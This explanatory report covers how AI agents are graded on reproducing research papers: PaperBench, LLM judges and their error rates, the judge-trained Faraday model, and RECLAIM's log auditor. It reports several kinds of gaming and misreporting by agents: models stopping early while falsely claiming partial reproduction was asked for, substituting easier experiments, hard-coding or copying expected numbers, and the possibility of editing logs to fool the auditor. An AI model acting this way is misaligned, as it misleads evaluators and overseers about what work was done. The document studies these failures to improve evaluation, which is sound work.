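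A rubric with only result leaves would also be easier to satisfy by accident. An agent that gets nearly the right accuracy with the wrong method would pass the result leaf, but should fail the code leaves. Starace and colleagues also considered using only code leaves, reasoning that fully correct code must produce the right results, but rejected this because nobody can be sure that complicated code is correct without running it.

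The argument against partial credit is that the purpose of reproducing a paper is to find out whether its result holds, and code that looks right but doesn't give the reported number leaves that question open. A weighted mean lets an agent make up for the missing result with many easier successes. In the worked example, an agent whose programs all ran but reproduced neither result would still score 50%.

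The leaves also overlap. A result can't appear unless the experiment ran, and the experiment can't run properly unless the code is right, but the formula counts the three as separate achievements. The rubrics list earlier steps before later ones but don't record which leaf depends on which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding these links in future, which could let a grader refuse credit for running an experiment whose code had already failed its own check.

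Partial credit made sense for ranking the weak agents of 2025, as long as readers didn't take a score of 67% to mean two thirds of a reproduction. It makes less sense for strong agents. Once an agent passes nearly all the code leaves, it falls short of a real reproduction mostly on the result leaves, and the single score doesn't show this. Publishing a separate score for the result leaves would solve most of the problem without changing the rubrics.

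### The 2025 results

OpenAI tested six models, with three runs for each paper. The main set-up used a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, which let the model decide when it had finished. Most models stopped early, reporting either that the reproduction was complete or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Many justified this by wrongly claiming that the instructions called for only a partial reproduction.

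PaperBench then introduces IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and tells the model to take only the next small step each time, and tests it with three of the models.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested |
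| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The best agent in the main set-up scored 21.0%. With the other scaffold, o1 nearly doubled its score while Claude's fell, so the ranking of the top two models depended on the scaffold's instructions, as it later did on CORE-Bench. The change of instructions helped o1 more than extra time did, which raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0% when the limit went from 12 hours to 36.

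The agents' reproduction scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes of the 12 hours allowed. Many of the papers involve training reinforcement-learning agents or fine-tuning language models, which usually takes much longer, so most of the scripts probably crashed early or ran only a small part of the experiments. A large share of the points must therefore have come from code that looked right to the judge.

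PaperBench compared AI agents with eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They covered four papers, with three people attempting each one independently and working part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. One paper's attempt ended after 24 hours, leaving three papers for the longer comparison. On those three, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

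The o1 agent led at first because it wrote a lot of code within an hour, but its score then mostly levelled off. The people spent their first hours reading and overtook it after about a day.

The comparison favours the people in several ways. Their figure comes from the best of three attempts, while o1's scores over time are averages of three runs. They worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. Even so, specialists with two working days earned less than half the available points, partly, perhaps, because some points are very hard to earn. Starace and colleagues found that even the papers' original code was often incomplete or contained bugs, and they did not expect it to score 100%.

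### Grading the code without running it

A 12-hour attempt at one paper with o1 cost about $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, and the LLM judge added $66 per paper. OpenAI therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips running reproduce.sh and grades only the code development leaves. The agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper. On this variant, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 43.4%.

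Code-Dev leaves out the step that produces results, so an agent can score 100% without its program ever outputting a number, as long as the judge finds the right steps in the code. The variant measures whether an agent can turn a paper into a plausible implementation, which is useful to know but does not show that the agent can reproduce the paper's results.

The code-only score also predicts the full score poorly. For o1, the correlation between the two was r = 0.48, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. Squaring it gives 0.23, so differences in the code-only score account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. The team also fitted a line to o1's scores:

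full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

According to this line, even a perfect code-only score would correspond to a full score of only 50%. The line can't be used to forecast scores for today's models, because it describes only o1, a 2024 model whose scores were far from perfect. It does show how many points o1 lost once somebody ran its code.

### Scores and system cards in 2026

The newest published scores are far higher. In August 2026 Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released its Qwen3.8 model with a table comparing it with its rivals. The row labelled "PaperBench" reads:

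| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |

These are Code-Dev scores, according to a note below the table. A reader who missed the note might conclude that agents had gone from 21% to 93% on the same test. The closest earlier figure is o1's 43.4%, and even that used a different scaffold and judge (Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and OpenAI used o3-mini). A change of judge probably can't explain most of a 50-point rise, so agents have almost certainly become much better at writing the code that a paper describes. A gap of two or three points between the leading models is much weaker evidence of a difference in ability.

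These scores cover only the code, so they don't show how often it reproduces the papers' results when somebody runs it on a fresh machine. Today's agents may do well on that too.

OpenAI has stopped reporting PaperBench results in the system cards of its leading models. A system card is a document, published with a new model, that describes how the developer tested it for risks. OpenAI used PaperBench in the section on self-improvement, which considers whether a model could do the work of an AI researcher. The last card to include it seems to be the one for GPT-5.2-Codex, from December 2025. For that card, OpenAI used only the ten papers that needed less than 10 gigabytes of outside data and gave the agent no web access. The model scored higher than any previous OpenAI model.

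OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't list PaperBench among its self-improvement tests, and the test is also missing from the company's cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 and its September card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company revised its tests because one of the older ones was close to its maximum score and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Neither was PaperBench, and the card doesn't give a reason for dropping it.

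Saturation is one possible reason. The data company Snorkel AI argues on its *PaperBench* page (2026) that a fixed, public set of 20 papers stops distinguishing good systems from great ones as models improve. Snorkel has a commercial interest in this argument because the same page promotes its own harder set of tasks, PaperBench+. The Code-Dev scores fit the argument, but we would need recent scores on the full version to confirm it.

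OpenAI's cards still include some paper reproduction. The GPT-6 Astra card reports results from ReproBAIT, a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and the test measures how close they come to the published performance. A version of Astra trained without the usual refusals reached 83% of that performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the score depends on how well the rebuilt model works, an agent gains little from code that looks right but performs badly.

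### Contamination and the cost of a rubric

The original code for almost every PaperBench paper is online. The blacklist stops an agent from visiting it during an attempt, but a model may already have learned from it in training. Starace and colleagues thought this contamination was unlikely to have affected the models of early 2025, because the papers were so recent, but warned that it could affect later models. By August 2026 the papers were about two years old, so the models in Qwen's table may well have seen the code.

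Nobody has shown how much memorised code raises the scores. It would not give an agent a full solution, because the original repositories often cover only part of a paper and don't include a reproduce.sh script. But it would help most with the code leaves, which are the only ones that count in Code-Dev.

Replacing the papers with newer ones would help, but each new paper needs a rubric. Writing one took several weeks from first reading to the author's approval, including many tens of hours of labour, and the team found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. o1 was good at summarising papers but couldn't reliably produce a complete rubric, and model-written rubrics were hard to check because they were complex. Newer models may do better. OpenAI also keeps a separate set of papers for internal use. This is a sensible safeguard for the company, but outsiders can't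 use those papers to check whether a high public score comes from skill or from memory.

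## Automated judges: how well a model can grade a reproduction

OpenAI's experts took tens of hours to grade an average PaperBench submission by hand, which means checking 416 leaves. Starace and colleagues estimate that this costs about $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour, while a model can do it for about $66. At 12 hours each, grading the 646 runs behind their results would have taken one expert almost four years of full-time work.

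Most other reproduction projects also use automated judges. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who built a system for reproducing social science results, compare it with ten others. Six use only an LLM judge, three (including CORE-Bench) use only fixed rules, and one uses both. A published score is therefore often one model's grade of another model's work, so it helps to know how often the judge is wrong.

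### SimpleJudge

PaperBench's judge, SimpleJudge, is a set of prompts around an ordinary language model, which was o3-mini in OpenAI's tests. It grades each leaf separately, using the paper, the addendum, the requirements that come just before the leaf in the tree, and the submission's files. If the files are too long for the model to read at once, it ranks them by relevance from their names alone and receives at most the top ten. It writes down what a correct attempt should look like, compares that with the files, and explains its verdict. Grading every leaf uses about 50 million input tokens (words or pieces of words) per paper.

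The ranking step can cause mistakes in large submissions. The prompt tells the model that it has been given every file and should treat anything missing as a failure. If the relevant function is in a file the model ranked eleventh, perhaps because the agent named it unhelpfully, the judge will probably fail a leaf that the agent met.

### JudgeEval

To measure SimpleJudge's accuracy, OpenAI's team built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, from partial reproductions of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some reproductions were written from scratch, and others were modified versions of the papers' original code. People graded every leaf, and the team treated their grades as correct.

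The table shows how five models performed as judges. Precision is the share of leaves the judge passed that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of leaves the human graders passed that the judge also passed. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All figures are averages across papers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1, all leaves | F1, code | F1, execution | F1, result | Cost per paper |
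|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

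OpenAI chose o3-mini as the judge because it nearly matched o1 for less than a tenth of the price. Starace and colleagues call o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human judge but accept that an expert would be more accurate.

o3-mini scored 0.83 overall but only 0.72 on code leaves, which is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. It did much better on result leaves, probably because comparing numbers in a log with numbers in a paper is easier than working out whether a long program does what a paper describes. The judge was least reliable on code leaves, where the agents of 2025 earned nearly all their points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main set-up, scored 35.4% on code leaves, 1.8% on execution leaves and 0.7% on result leaves. PaperBench Code-Dev, the variant on which agents got the high scores of 2026, has only code leaves, although its users have since moved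 to stronger judges.

### What judge errors do to a score

Suppose that an attempt truly meets a share q of its leaves. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of met leaves that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of unmet leaves that it passes. If these rates don't depend on how much weight a leaf carries, then on average:

expected score = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

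As a hypothetical example, if a judge had a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.17, an attempt that truly meets 20% of its leaves would score about 30% (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17), and one that meets 80% would score about 70%. A real gap of 60 points would look like 40, because errors of this kind pull scores towards the middle.

We can't work out these rates from an F1 score of 0.83. The three imaginary judges below would all get that score on a test set in which half the leaves were met.

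| Judge | Passes met leaves | Passes unmet leaves | A true 20% reads as | A true 80% reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 83% | 17% | 30% | 70% |
| Lenient | 95% | 34% | 46% | 83% |
| Strict | 72% | 1.5% | 16% | 58% |

The lenient judge would score a poor attempt almost three times as high as the strict one would. Publishing precision and recall as well as F1 helps, but readers also need to know what share of the test leaves were met to calculate the false positive rate.

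The rates can also change with the work being graded. OpenAI's o3-mini agent scored only 2.6% on PaperBench, which would be impossible if the judge passed 17% of unmet leaves in every attempt. A judge can easily fail missing code but is more likely to wrongly pass code that is nearly right, so false passes probably matter more for today's strong agents than they did for the weak ones of 2025.

Under the formula, a judge with the balanced rates would give even a perfect attempt only 83% on average. Qwen's judge gave Qwen3.8-Max 93.0% on Code-Dev, so this judge must pass more than 83% of met leaves. We can't tell from the score how many unmet leaves it also passes, so we don't know how close the true figure is to 93%.

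### Newer models as judges

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 more recent models as judges of single requirements. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, of which 843 come from agents working on software. For these 843, the judge reads a record of everything the agent did, about 49,000 tokens on average, and decides whether the agent met one requirement. Two groups of people independently labelled every case, agreed on 90.4%, and then settled the rest.

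The benchmark's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements that a judge passes and the share of unmet ones that it fails. It is more useful here than F1 because doubling it and subtracting one gives TPR − FPR, the factor by which the judge shrinks a real gap between agents. GPT-5.4 did best on the software cases, with 89.4%, close to the 90.5% that human labellers averaged against the final labels. With that judge, a real gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as about 8. GPT-5.4 is considerably better than the judges of early 2025, and models released since may be better still. However, the cases are not paper reproductions, and Peng's team removed about 6% of the requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to check from the evidence. A rubric for a real paper may contain such requirements.

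When judges made mistakes, they usually accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement or added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. On the software cases, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Claude was strict, so a judge that is strict on one kind of task may be lenient on another.

Benchmark builders have tried several ways to make judges cheaper or steadier, with mixed results. OpenAI's team merged the lower branches of a rubric so that the judge gave one score to each group of leaves. On one submission this cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the score, but the team also saw cases where it worked badly. Peng and colleagues found that asking about four or five requirements in one call lowered every tested model's accuracy on software cases, often by more than ten points.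 Asking the same question three to five times and taking the majority answer helped. Further votes added almost nothing, because voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### When the verdict depends on the judge

The choice of judge matters even more when a judge has to rate a whole paper. *AI-Researcher* (2025) presents a system that does research in the areas of 22 published papers and writes its own papers, which a language model then rates against the human ones. The system's builders count a paper as near human quality if it scores −1.0 or higher, where lower scores mean the human paper is better by a wider margin. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the share of papers judged comparable to the human original ranged from 13.64% (3 of 22) to 81.82% (18 of 22), depending on the judging model.

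Part of the swing probably comes from the cut-off. If many papers sit near −1.0, a slightly more generous judge moves most of them above it. *AI-Researcher* also reports the average rating, which better shows how far apart two judges are. But a reader who saw only one of the two percentages would think the result was much more settled than it is.

Salunkhe's team also cites Agent Laboratory, another system that writes research papers. LLM reviewers gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, and human reviewers gave them 3.8.

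A model judge did better in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which had experts compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, and matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting one expert's choice. The experts found the task hard too, which is one reason to prefer narrow requirements, on which Peng's labellers agreed about nine times in ten, to overall ratings.

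### Can a judge share the agent's weaknesses?

Errors that a judge shares with the agent are more worrying than random errors, which make a benchmark score noisier but don't favour any agent. Suppose a paper describes a step ambiguously and the agent misinterprets it. If the judge is the same model, or a model with similar training, it may well make the same mistake and pass the code, and nobody could tell from the score.

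Ding and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a language model with chemistry tools. Its builders found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

Some evidence favours automated judges. The mistakes made by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude overlapped by only about 21% on the software cases in RuVerBench, so a panel of them should catch many errors that any one would make. In PaperBench, o3-mini graded its own attempts and gave them the lowest score of the six models, but those attempts were so poor that this is a weak test of favouritism. Settling whether judges favour their own model would require collecting near-miss attempts by several models, having people grade them, and checking whether each judge passes more of the errors made by its own model.

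The problem gets worse if a model also writes the rubric, because a misreading can enter before grading begins. PaperBench relied on the papers' authors to correct its rubrics, which is slow. Automatic methods for improving a rubric can mislead if success is measured by how often the judges agree with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests a way to clarify rubrics without human data. After the changes, judges agreed more often with each other, but no more often with people.

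A vague requirement also leaves the tolerance to the judge. If a rubric requires that a figure support the paper's claim, rather than that an accuracy be within one point of 79%, the judge has to decide how close is close enough. A lenient judge then has the same effect as a wide numerical tolerance.

### Faraday: a grader as a training reward

All these concerns apply when developers use the judge's score to train an agent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Inherent did this. Its task collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science. For each task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro blanks out one results figure in a paper, and the agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor to reproduce it. Few of the original experiments fit within these limits, so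 the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure. The rubric covers how closely the reproduced figure matches the original, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment implements what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it cheated. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, then acts as judge. It sees the original figure, has ten minutes to explore the agent's files, and can rerun code. The score is the average of its five marks, each out of 1.

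Inherent used this score as the reward for training Faraday, a small open model (Qwen3.6-27B) that directs a coding agent. Late in training and in the final tests, that agent was also GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the same model wrote much of the code and graded it. By the judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 training tasks and on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks.

Faraday trained for hundreds of steps to score well with this judge and its rivals did not, so its lead could come from better science or from learning what the judge rewards. Training on a judge also makes any earlier measurement of its accuracy less reliable. If the judge passes some kinds of flawed work, training will tend to produce more of that work, and the false positive rate will rise even if the judge stays the same.

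Inherent compared the judge with people in a blind study. Participants who had or nearly had doctorates ranked six attempts at the same task from best to worst. The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, (1 + τ) / 2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. The table also includes a simpler judge that used the same prompt for every task instead of a rubric.

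| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Fixed-prompt judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Fixed-prompt judge with a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubrics made Falck and colleagues' judge much more consistent with itself but hardly brought it closer to people, the same pattern as in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Their conclusion that the judge reliably captures human taste therefore seems too generous. Where the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair of attempts, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.109). But the team chose the ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. People didn't agree with each other very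 often either.

A second study supports Faraday more strongly, but it included only cases where the judge had already placed Faraday at least 0.2 ahead of both Claude and GPT-5.5. Eleven people ranked the three systems' attempts, again without knowing which was which. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, well above the third expected by chance. This shows that people usually agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large lead. As Falck's team says, it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

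The team also read the attempts where Faraday had its largest leads and described real scientific differences. In one task, the original experiment had an AI system improve itself through an evolutionary search. Faraday ran such a search, while the rival agent typed in the result the search was supposed to find, so a judge should favor Faraday's attempt. Falck and colleagues argue that judging a whole attempt afterwards gives an agent less to exploit than a fixed test written in advance. That may be right for crude tricks such as copying a number, but Faraday only matched Claude on the judge's scores for avoiding cheating and for implementing the paper's method faithfully.

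### The original authors as graders

A grader who has spent months on the same question is at the opposite extreme from an automated judge. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a project led from Princeton University. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the main research question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent never sees the paper or the result it is supposed to reach, so these are not reproductions, but they show what a very well-informed human grader adds.

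The team did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. The authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. A repeat on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, had nearly all the same problems.

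This contrasts sharply with a judge calling 82% of AI-written papers comparable to human ones, but it doesn't show that automated reviewers are always too generous. The agents had to submit their drafts for AI review while they worked, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers also raised many of the objections that the authors raised later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The automated reviewers therefore reached the right verdict in these two cases, though both were easy because the papers were clearly poor.

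Grading by the original authors has its own biases. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account for general readers, members of the team say that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress, which could have influenced how they did the research. The team published the reviews so that others can check them, along with the agent's work on one of the two papers. The other paper was still confidential.

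Ordinary peer review isn't much more reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. The authors in a shadow evaluation know far more about the question than a typical reviewer, but each needs days to grade one paper, so the study has only two.

### How far the safeguards go

Benchmark builders can keep the rubric hidden and have people write it, as OpenAI did for PaperBench. Hiding it stops the agent from writing code to fit the checklist, and having people write it removes many misreadings before grading starts. But a model still has to apply the rubric, so the judge's errors remain. OpenAI also released its rubrics with the benchmark in 2025, so later models may have seen them in training.

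Using papers newer than the models removes the chance that an agent remembers the answer. Most of Replica's papers are famous, so the models have almost certainly read about them. Falck's team argues that this matters little because nobody ever published the process behind the figures. Yet every agent scored lower on more recent papers. The team suggests that the models know less about recent work or that recent experiments need more computing power, and the scores are consistent with either explanation. In a small additional test with more time and hardware, three of the eight papers came out after the models' training data ended. Newer papers do not improve the judge, though, and it may even find an unfamiliar method harder to grade.

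Some judges recompute numbers instead of trusting the ones an agent reports. The judge for Replica can rerun code, although it has ten minutes to check work that may have taken an hour, and the auditor in RECLAIM recalculates metrics from a run's saved outputs. Recomputing is the best protection against an agent that reports a number its program never produced, because a persuasive write-up can do little to change the result. But it doesn't show whether the program ran the right experiment.

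Human spot checks go furthest, because they can measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. Rearranging the formula above gives:

true share = (observed score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the illustrative rates, an observed 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.17) / 0.66, or about 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that uses the same two rates, which evaluators estimate from a sample graded by both people and the judge. Its confidence intervals include the uncertainty from both that sample and the test itself.

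The sample has to be fairly large. If a judge passes 83 of 100 met leaves, the 95% margin of error on its TPR is about 7 points either way. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 600 met leaves, and measuring the FPR as precisely takes about 600 unmet ones. Together, that is about as many leaves as three average PaperBench submissions contain, which would take an expert about a week to grade at OpenAI's estimate of 12 hours per submission. In practice the sample would have to be larger, because leaves from the same paper are not independent.

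A benchmark could do that once, but a single check may not be enough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same human-graded sample to correct several models' scores without justification, because the judge may make different mistakes on each model's work. Suppose two agents each meet half their leaves, and the judge passes 83% of the met leaves for both. If it also passes 17% of the first agent's unmet leaves but 27% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more convincing documentation, the agents will score 50% and 55%. That false 5-point lead is twice the 2.5-point gap between the top two models in Qwen's table. To confirm a gap that small, people would need to grade a new sample of work from each of those two models.

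## RECLAIM: a fixed target and an audit of the logs

PaperBench's judge answers hundreds of small questions about each submission. In RECLAIM, a benchmark from September 2026, the judge mainly has to decide whether the agent's own experiment produced a result that the benchmark's builders chose beforehand. The benchmark covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues give the agent the text, links to whatever its authors released, the result to reproduce and a budget of computing time.

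### Choosing the target

One of the 100 papers presents SharpZO, a way to adapt a model that links images with text to a new classification task without the backward passes that training normally needs. Its target has five parts:

| Part | SharpZO's target |
|---|---|
| Configuration | SharpZO applied to a standard image-and-text model (CLIP ViT-B/16), with 16 training examples per class |
| Metric | accuracy |
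| Value | 79.42% |
| Scope | the test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images |
| Threshold | close to the reported value |

"Close" means within the margin stated in the paper or, if there is none, within 5% of the value. For SharpZO, the 5% rule accepts any result from about 75.4% to 83.4%. Of the 100 targets, 62 require a result that is close in this sense. Another 21 require the method to beat a baseline by any margin, and 14 require it to clear a fixed threshold.

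The team picks the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's central claim, which is rarely the headline experiment. They estimate that the one for SharpZO would take about four minutes on an H100, a high-end Nvidia graphics processor. This keeps the benchmark affordable, but a pass leaves the paper's larger experiments untested. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, read the papers and proposed the targets, and a member of the team reviewed every field. The same model is one of the four agents in the benchmark and came last, so proposing the targets doesn't seem to have helped it.

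The 5% rule is too loose for some claims. One target comes from a paper on LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models are built. The paper reports a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 25.76 with the method and 26.73 without it. The rule accepts anything up to 27.05, so a model trained without the method would pass on the number alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the agents, measured 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it. The judge noted that the gap had narrowed but still counted the paper as reproduced. The agent got close to the target, but its improvement was 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper, which is much weaker evidence that the method helps.

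### Substituting an easier experiment

An agent that can't run the required experiment may run an easier one, report the number and claim to have finished. Ding and colleagues call this "self-stopping at a weaker target". They point out that releasing the code doesn't expose it, because the easier experiment does run. A grader can detect it only by comparing the run with a target chosen in advance, as RECLAIM's auditor does.

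The agent sees the target's metric, value, scope and type of threshold, but has to work out the configuration from the paper. The instructions forbid using a different model size or only a subset of the test data.

Salunkhe and colleagues label 46 of the 400 runs "wrong experiment", because agents sometimes switched experiments even though the target was fixed. In one of these runs, the paper compared several ways of finding the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour. Before writing any code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a different method from the one in the target because it was "the cleanest to implement", and it never measured the required one. A grader who accepted any experiment from the paper might have passed this run.

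Because the target is fixed, any mistake in it remains. For a paper on object detection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the model released with the paper and got exactly the reported 46.3%. The judge gave it 4 out of 10, "not reproduced", because the stored configuration described training the model for 24 epochs (passes through the data). The agent had never seen that configuration, and its instructions told it to evaluate a released model instead of retraining when the paper's headline result came from one. The team's estimate of 0.64 H100-hours for the task also looks far too low for that training. The run counts as a wrong experiment, but the mistake seems to be in the target.

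### Run, Retrain and Reimplement

Most earlier benchmarks either chose papers with working code or withheld the code from every agent. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted papers into three tiers to measure how much an agent's success depends on what each paper's authors released.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Share of 687 papers | Papers in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
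| Run | code, data and model weights | execute the code | 33% | 34 |
| Retrain | code and data | train the model, then evaluate it | 44% | 33 |
| Reimplement | no code, but the data is public | rebuild the method from the paper | 13% | 33 |

The shares come from a random sample of 1,000 papers. The classifying model looked for each paper's code, data and weights online and in its supplementary files, and could fully verify 687 papers. Of these, 5% needed something outsiders could not get, and 5% had no experiments to reproduce. The shares are rough because the team checked by hand only the 200 papers from which it chose the final set.

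The final set has the same number of papers from each tier, although papers without code are much less common at the conference. It excludes papers that depend on a paid model service or whose target would take more than 96 H100-hours. The remaining papers got budgets of 8, 32 or 96 hours, depending on how much compute they were estimated to need.

The RECLAIM team checked only that the materials were available. Unlike CORE-Bench's builders, they didn't confirm that any of the 100 results could be reproduced, so the score a perfect agent would get is unknown.

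### The audit, step by step

An agent has up to 300 rounds of tool use on a shared computing cluster, then fills in a report with its measurements and its own verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 then has about 25 rounds to audit the files. None of the four agents runs on an Anthropic model, so the auditor never grades its own work.

1. The auditor finds the table cell in the paper that the target comes from, and reads how the authors measured it.
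2. It opens the agent's report, which it has instructions to treat as a set of unverified claims, and looks up the files that the report cites.
3. It traces each number to the command that produced it and looks for signs that the command really ran, such as a plausible running time and output files created during the run.
4. It compares the dataset, split, model size and settings in that command with the target.
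5. It tries to refute the number. It searches the agent's code for the value typed in as a constant, for example, and checks whether a results file is older than the run. If the paper claims that one method beats another, it checks the baseline's number just as strictly.
6. Where the run saved its predictions, the auditor can write a short script and recompute the metric. It never repeats the experiment itself.

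In one successful run, on a forecasting model called Toto, the auditor ran the authors' scoring step on the agent's raw predictions and got 0.617, the same value as the agent.

The auditor flags each problem with a type and a severity. The types include a constant typed into the code, a number copied from the paper, the wrong data split and an easier metric. A high-severity flag means the number doesn't come from a valid experiment. Ordinary code then sets the score to zero, whatever score the auditor gave, so the auditor can't excuse a missing experiment because the answer is correct. The auditor gave 53 runs a high-severity flag.

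If an agent reads the answer from a results file that the authors released and says so, the run can score at most 4. If it presents the same number as its own measurement, the run scores 0.

Without a high-severity flag, the score depends on how far the run got.

| Score | What the run did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | ran the right experiment and met the threshold, with at most minor deviations | reproduced |
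| 6–7 | usually, ran the right experiment but missed the threshold | partial |
| 2–5 | strayed far from the method, crashed, or never produced a valid number | not reproduced |
| 1 | left nothing that the auditor could verify | unverifiable |
| 0 | broke the integrity rules | disqualified |

An agent could cheat the audit by editing the log of its commands, because the log is in a folder the agent can write to and nothing checks whether it has been changed. Salunkhe and colleagues disclose this and rely on the auditor to be suspicious. Keeping a second copy of the log where the agent can't reach it would be a better safeguard.

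Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. With their grades taken as correct, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82. PaperBench's judge scored almost the same, but 0.82 is harder to reach here because so few runs succeed that random guessing would score only about 0.18.

The auditor passed 73 runs. If the human graders passed the same number, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both passed about 60 runs, the auditor alone passed about 13, and the graders alone passed about 13. The auditor's total would then be right even though about 26 of its individual verdicts were wrong. Since only one person graded each run, we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

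### Results

The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 runs, or 18%. Each agent tried each paper once.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

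Every agent did worst when it had to rebuild the method without code. Missing model weights made less difference. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did noticeably worse on Retrain papers than on Run papers, and with about 33 papers in each tier, even that gap could be chance. Weighting its rates on the three tiers by how common each tier is in the sample gives an overall rate of about 30%.

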